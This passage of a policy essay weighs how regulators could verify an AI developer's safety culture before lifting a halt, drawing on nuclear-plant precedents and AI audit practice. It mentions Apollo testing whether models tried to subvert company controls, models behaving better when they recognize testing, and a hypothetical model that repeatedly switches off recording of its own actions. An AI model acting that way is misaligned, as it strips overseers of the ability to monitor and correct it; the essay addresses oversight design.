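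The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers may sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closer to the idea of safety culture. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include staff who can challenge decisions, reporting channels that people use, anonymous surveys in which employees say they are comfortable raising concerns, and an absence of retaliation. The surveys alone would be weak evidence, because surveys at nuclear plants predicted later performance poorly.

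Signatories to the code must also use independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models, unless they search and cannot find qualified ones. The AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the company if it refuses. That could keep a model off the European market but would not necessarily stop the company from training another.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel and regular updates on their reports. By contrast, the NRC's rule against retaliation covers pipefitters as well as safety analysts. An engineer outside an AI company's safety teams might be the first to notice a problem but would have to rely on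 more general employment law.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls on Congress to go further and proposes principles for legislation. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and measures to pace development. Under these principles, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

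David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase usually means that established firms shape rules to suit themselves, often at the expense of smaller rivals. The worry is reasonable if every developer must pay for permanent evaluators, since Anthropic and Accenture are planning to spend $2 billion between them. It is less persuasive as an objection to a check that applies only after a company has failed.

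In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a team led by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposes that auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims and assess their practices against standards. The proposal grades audits on four levels, based on how much confidence they can justify. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

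If the developer had hidden safety warnings, a restart would call for a level near the top of that scale. Most current arrangements assume the company is cooperating in good faith. Transluce, for example, has to ask OpenAI for any extra access, which would be a poor way to investigate a company suspected of concealment.

### Testing the reactor model piece by piece

Some parts of the Millstone and Davis-Besse checks already exist for AI in a weak form:

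| Part of the reactor model | What exists for AI | What a halted developer would need |
|---|---|---|
| A written standard | Developers' own safety frameworks and published claims | A version that the regulator fixes at the time of the halt |
| A sample of systems | Assessors study selected models, tests and training runs | A sample chosen by the regulator or by lot |
| A verifier the regulator approves | Developers choose their evaluators | A legal power to reject a verifier or its staff |
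| Simultaneous reporting | Developers see reports first and can have material removed | A complete copy for the regulator on the same day |
| Protected interviews | About 15 interviews at Anthropic; pre-approved staff at OpenAI | Private interviews with anyone the verifier chooses |
| Inspectors who check the verifier | Voluntary government testing of models | A government team with its own right of entry |
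| Oversight after restart | Voluntary embedding; yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 | A fixed period of checks, written into the order |

A written standard is the hardest part of outside verification to build for the models themselves. Sargent & Lundy could check a pump against requirements that the NRC had accepted before the plant ran, but an AI developer writes its own safety framework and can change it. Holding the developer to one version would solve that problem, but many frameworks contain promises so vague that a verifier could not show they had been broken.

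Apollo's work at OpenAI suggests a better approach, which is to test specific claims. Apollo tests four, including that models have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use. A single confirmed attempt would disprove that claim. A regulator could write similar claims about an organization, for example that every serious safety warning reaches the person who decides on a release.

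Sampling may be easier than at a reactor. AI developers keep messages, code changes and records of training runs in searchable form, so a verifier could examine a far larger share than 15 systems out of 88. The verifier could also use AI to read these records, much as METR used its free access mostly to analyse data. But it should use another company's model, so that it doesn't rely on the halted developer's own product to find evidence against that developer.

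Few qualified verifiers exist. METR works at Anthropic and OpenAI, and early in 2026 it also assessed risks from AI agents inside Google and Meta, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. If its methods miss a kind of risk, they may miss it at all four companies. The NRC faced a similar shortage of independent engineers at Millstone.

The shortage is less serious for the human side of the inquiry, so that half of the Millstone model carries over better than the engineering half. Little Harbor did not need reactor designers to find that managers were slow to deal with supervisors who caused trouble. Investigators from aviation, banking or nuclear power could learn enough about an AI company to examine how it treats dissent, if a few technical experts helped them judge whether a warning deserved attention.

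Simultaneous reporting would require only a regulator to receive the reports. Anthropic removed METR's evidence because rivals might read it, which is no reason to withhold it from a regulator bound to secrecy. The public would still see less than it did at Millstone, where anyone could read Sargent & Lundy's discrepancy reports online. Government inspectors would have to make up for the lost public scrutiny by repeating some of the verifier's work.

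Private interviews would need more than a change of contract. Many AI employees own shares in their employer, so they could lose much of their wealth as well as their jobs if the result were bad. Davis-Besse workers, who had much less at stake, admitted to feeling some pressure. Interviewers should ask about specific events they can check in the records and give less weight to general statements of confidence.

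Oversight after a restart is harder for AI because the models change quickly. A reactor runs for years with the same pumps, so an inspection stays relevant. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on a broad index of benchmarks rose about as much in one year as they previously had in two. A yearly audit might therefore describe models that the company no longer uses. Findings about how managers treat warnings should stay relevant longer, though rapid hiring can quickly erode good habits.

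Verifiers would face two difficulties at an AI developer that have no real counterpart at a reactor. First, anyone can tell whether a reactor is running, but an AI developer can stop selling a model and still use it to write code, run experiments and train its successor. An order must specify which of these activities have to stop, and inspectors need records of computer use to confirm that they have. Second, models may recognize that they are being tested and behave better than usual, which Apollo gives as one limit of testing a finished model.

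### A hypothetical halt

The following case is hypothetical. A developer's monitoring team notices that a new model, in use inside the company, has several times switched off the recording of its own actions. Two engineers write warnings. A vice president deletes the warnings from the file that executives read before approving a release, and moves one of the engineers to another team. After release the model does the same thing on a customer's network, and the warnings become public. A regulator, which in this example has the legal power to halt developers, issues an order with six terms:

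1. The company stops training new models and stops using the affected model, except in tests that the regulator allows. It may keep selling older models.
2. It preserves all relevant records and searches the past two years for other warnings that someone altered, delayed or dropped.
3. It establishes who knew about the deletion and why nobody corrected it, and deals with the causes.
4. It proposes an outside verifier. The regulator approves the firm, pays it and charges the company.
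5. The verifier may interview anyone in private, and sends its findings to the regulator and the company at the same time.
6. The halt ends when the company meets criteria that the regulator publishes before the checks begin.

Letting the company sell older models gives it income while the checks continue. General Motors gave up on Cruise before anyone had to decide whether Cruise was fit to return.

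The verifier then gathers several kinds of evidence:

| Check | Evidence that would pass | Evidence that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat part of the company's search for old warnings | Nothing serious that the company had missed | A suppressed warning that the company knew about and did not report |
| Send 30 realistic test warnings through ordinary staff | All reach the right executive promptly and unaltered | A manager blocks or softens one without a good reason |
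| Interview everyone in the monitoring and release teams, and a random sample of other staff | People describe recent objections and the answers they received | Several members of a team describe pressure to keep quiet |
| Review dismissals, transfers and bonuses since the halt | Sound reasons on file; the company finds and reverses its own mistakes | A reprisal that managers concealed |
| Follow real warnings to a decision | Managers change a plan at some cost when the evidence justifies it | Managers dismiss well-founded warnings to protect the schedule |

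The test warnings measure what the company does, which a survey cannot. If managers still blocked one warning in ten, the chance that all 30 would get through is 0.9^30, or about 4%. If they blocked only one in 100, it would be about 74%. The test would expose a habit of suppression but could easily miss a manager who blocks only the rare warning that threatens an important launch. Managers may also suspect that a warning is a test. For both reasons, the verifier also needs the last check in the table, although a real warning that is expensive to act on may not arise within a few months.

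If the verifier searches for old warnings only by rechecking the company's list, it will miss any the company left off. It should instead start from the messages that monitoring staff sent in the weeks before each release, and trace what happened to every concern they raised.

Suppose all 30 test warnings arrive, most people speak freely, and the company has replaced the vice president, but four members of one evaluation team say their manager still discourages written objections. The regulator should refuse a full restart until the company corrects the problem and passes a new round of tests in that team. An average across the company would look good, as it did in the first version of the self-rating tool at Davis-Besse, but the next serious warning might well come from that team.

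If the company later passes, the regulator could let it resume in stages, as the NRC did when Millstone Unit 3 paused on its way to full power. The company might first train a model no larger than its last one, then stop while the verifier reads the monitoring records and checks what happened to each warning. Outside checks would continue for several years, including a review before each much larger training run, since reviews on fixed dates would not keep pace with the company as well.

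### The case for relying on such proof

At the hypothetical company, someone deleted the warnings, and an employee suffered for writing one. A verifier with full access could establish both facts, and could later determine whether similar warnings were getting through, without having to settle how dangerous advanced AI is.

Employees' warnings are also worth protecting, because employees see a model at work every day and may notice problems that the regulator's staff didn't think to test for. If they can speak and be heard, the regulator gains hundreds of informed observers it couldn't hire itself.

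METR's work at Anthropic offers some encouragement. METR had a small team, no legal powers and an agreement that let the company remove evidence, but it still found that a public statement was less candid than the private one. A verifier acting under an order could do more. Without a verifier, the regulator would have to either accept the company's word or keep the company shut indefinitely, and it would face heavy pressure to accept the company's word.

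### The case against

The most serious objection is that a company can be honest, careful and willing to listen, and still build a dangerous model. Amodei argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence theory of alignment", and complains that Amodei asserts without argument that things will go well if everyone does their job.

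Proof that an organization has reformed is good evidence that its next model will be safer if Amodei is right, but much weaker evidence if nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe. Engineers understood how a pressurized-water reactor could fail, so a well-run plant that matched its design was probably safe. Frontier models have no accepted design, and the employees who are now free to raise concerns may not know what to look for.

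Competition strengthens the objection. A developer that spent a year closed would fall far behind its rivals and return under pressure to hurry. Millstone's owner also lost money during its shutdown, but the reactor produced the same electricity when it restarted. The regulator would face pressure too, especially if the company's models were important to the armed forces or the economy. The government could then use a verifier's approval to justify a decision it had already made.

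Pressure of this kind is a reason to publish the criteria early and keep the verifier in place after the restart, but it does not make the evidence about the organization worthless. The first objection does limit what that evidence can support. At Millstone, the Commission also had Sargent & Lundy's findings on the engineering. An AI regulator could learn from a verifier that warnings now reached the people in charge, but it would still need separate evidence about the next model, and it has no equivalent of the design and licensing basis to check the model against.
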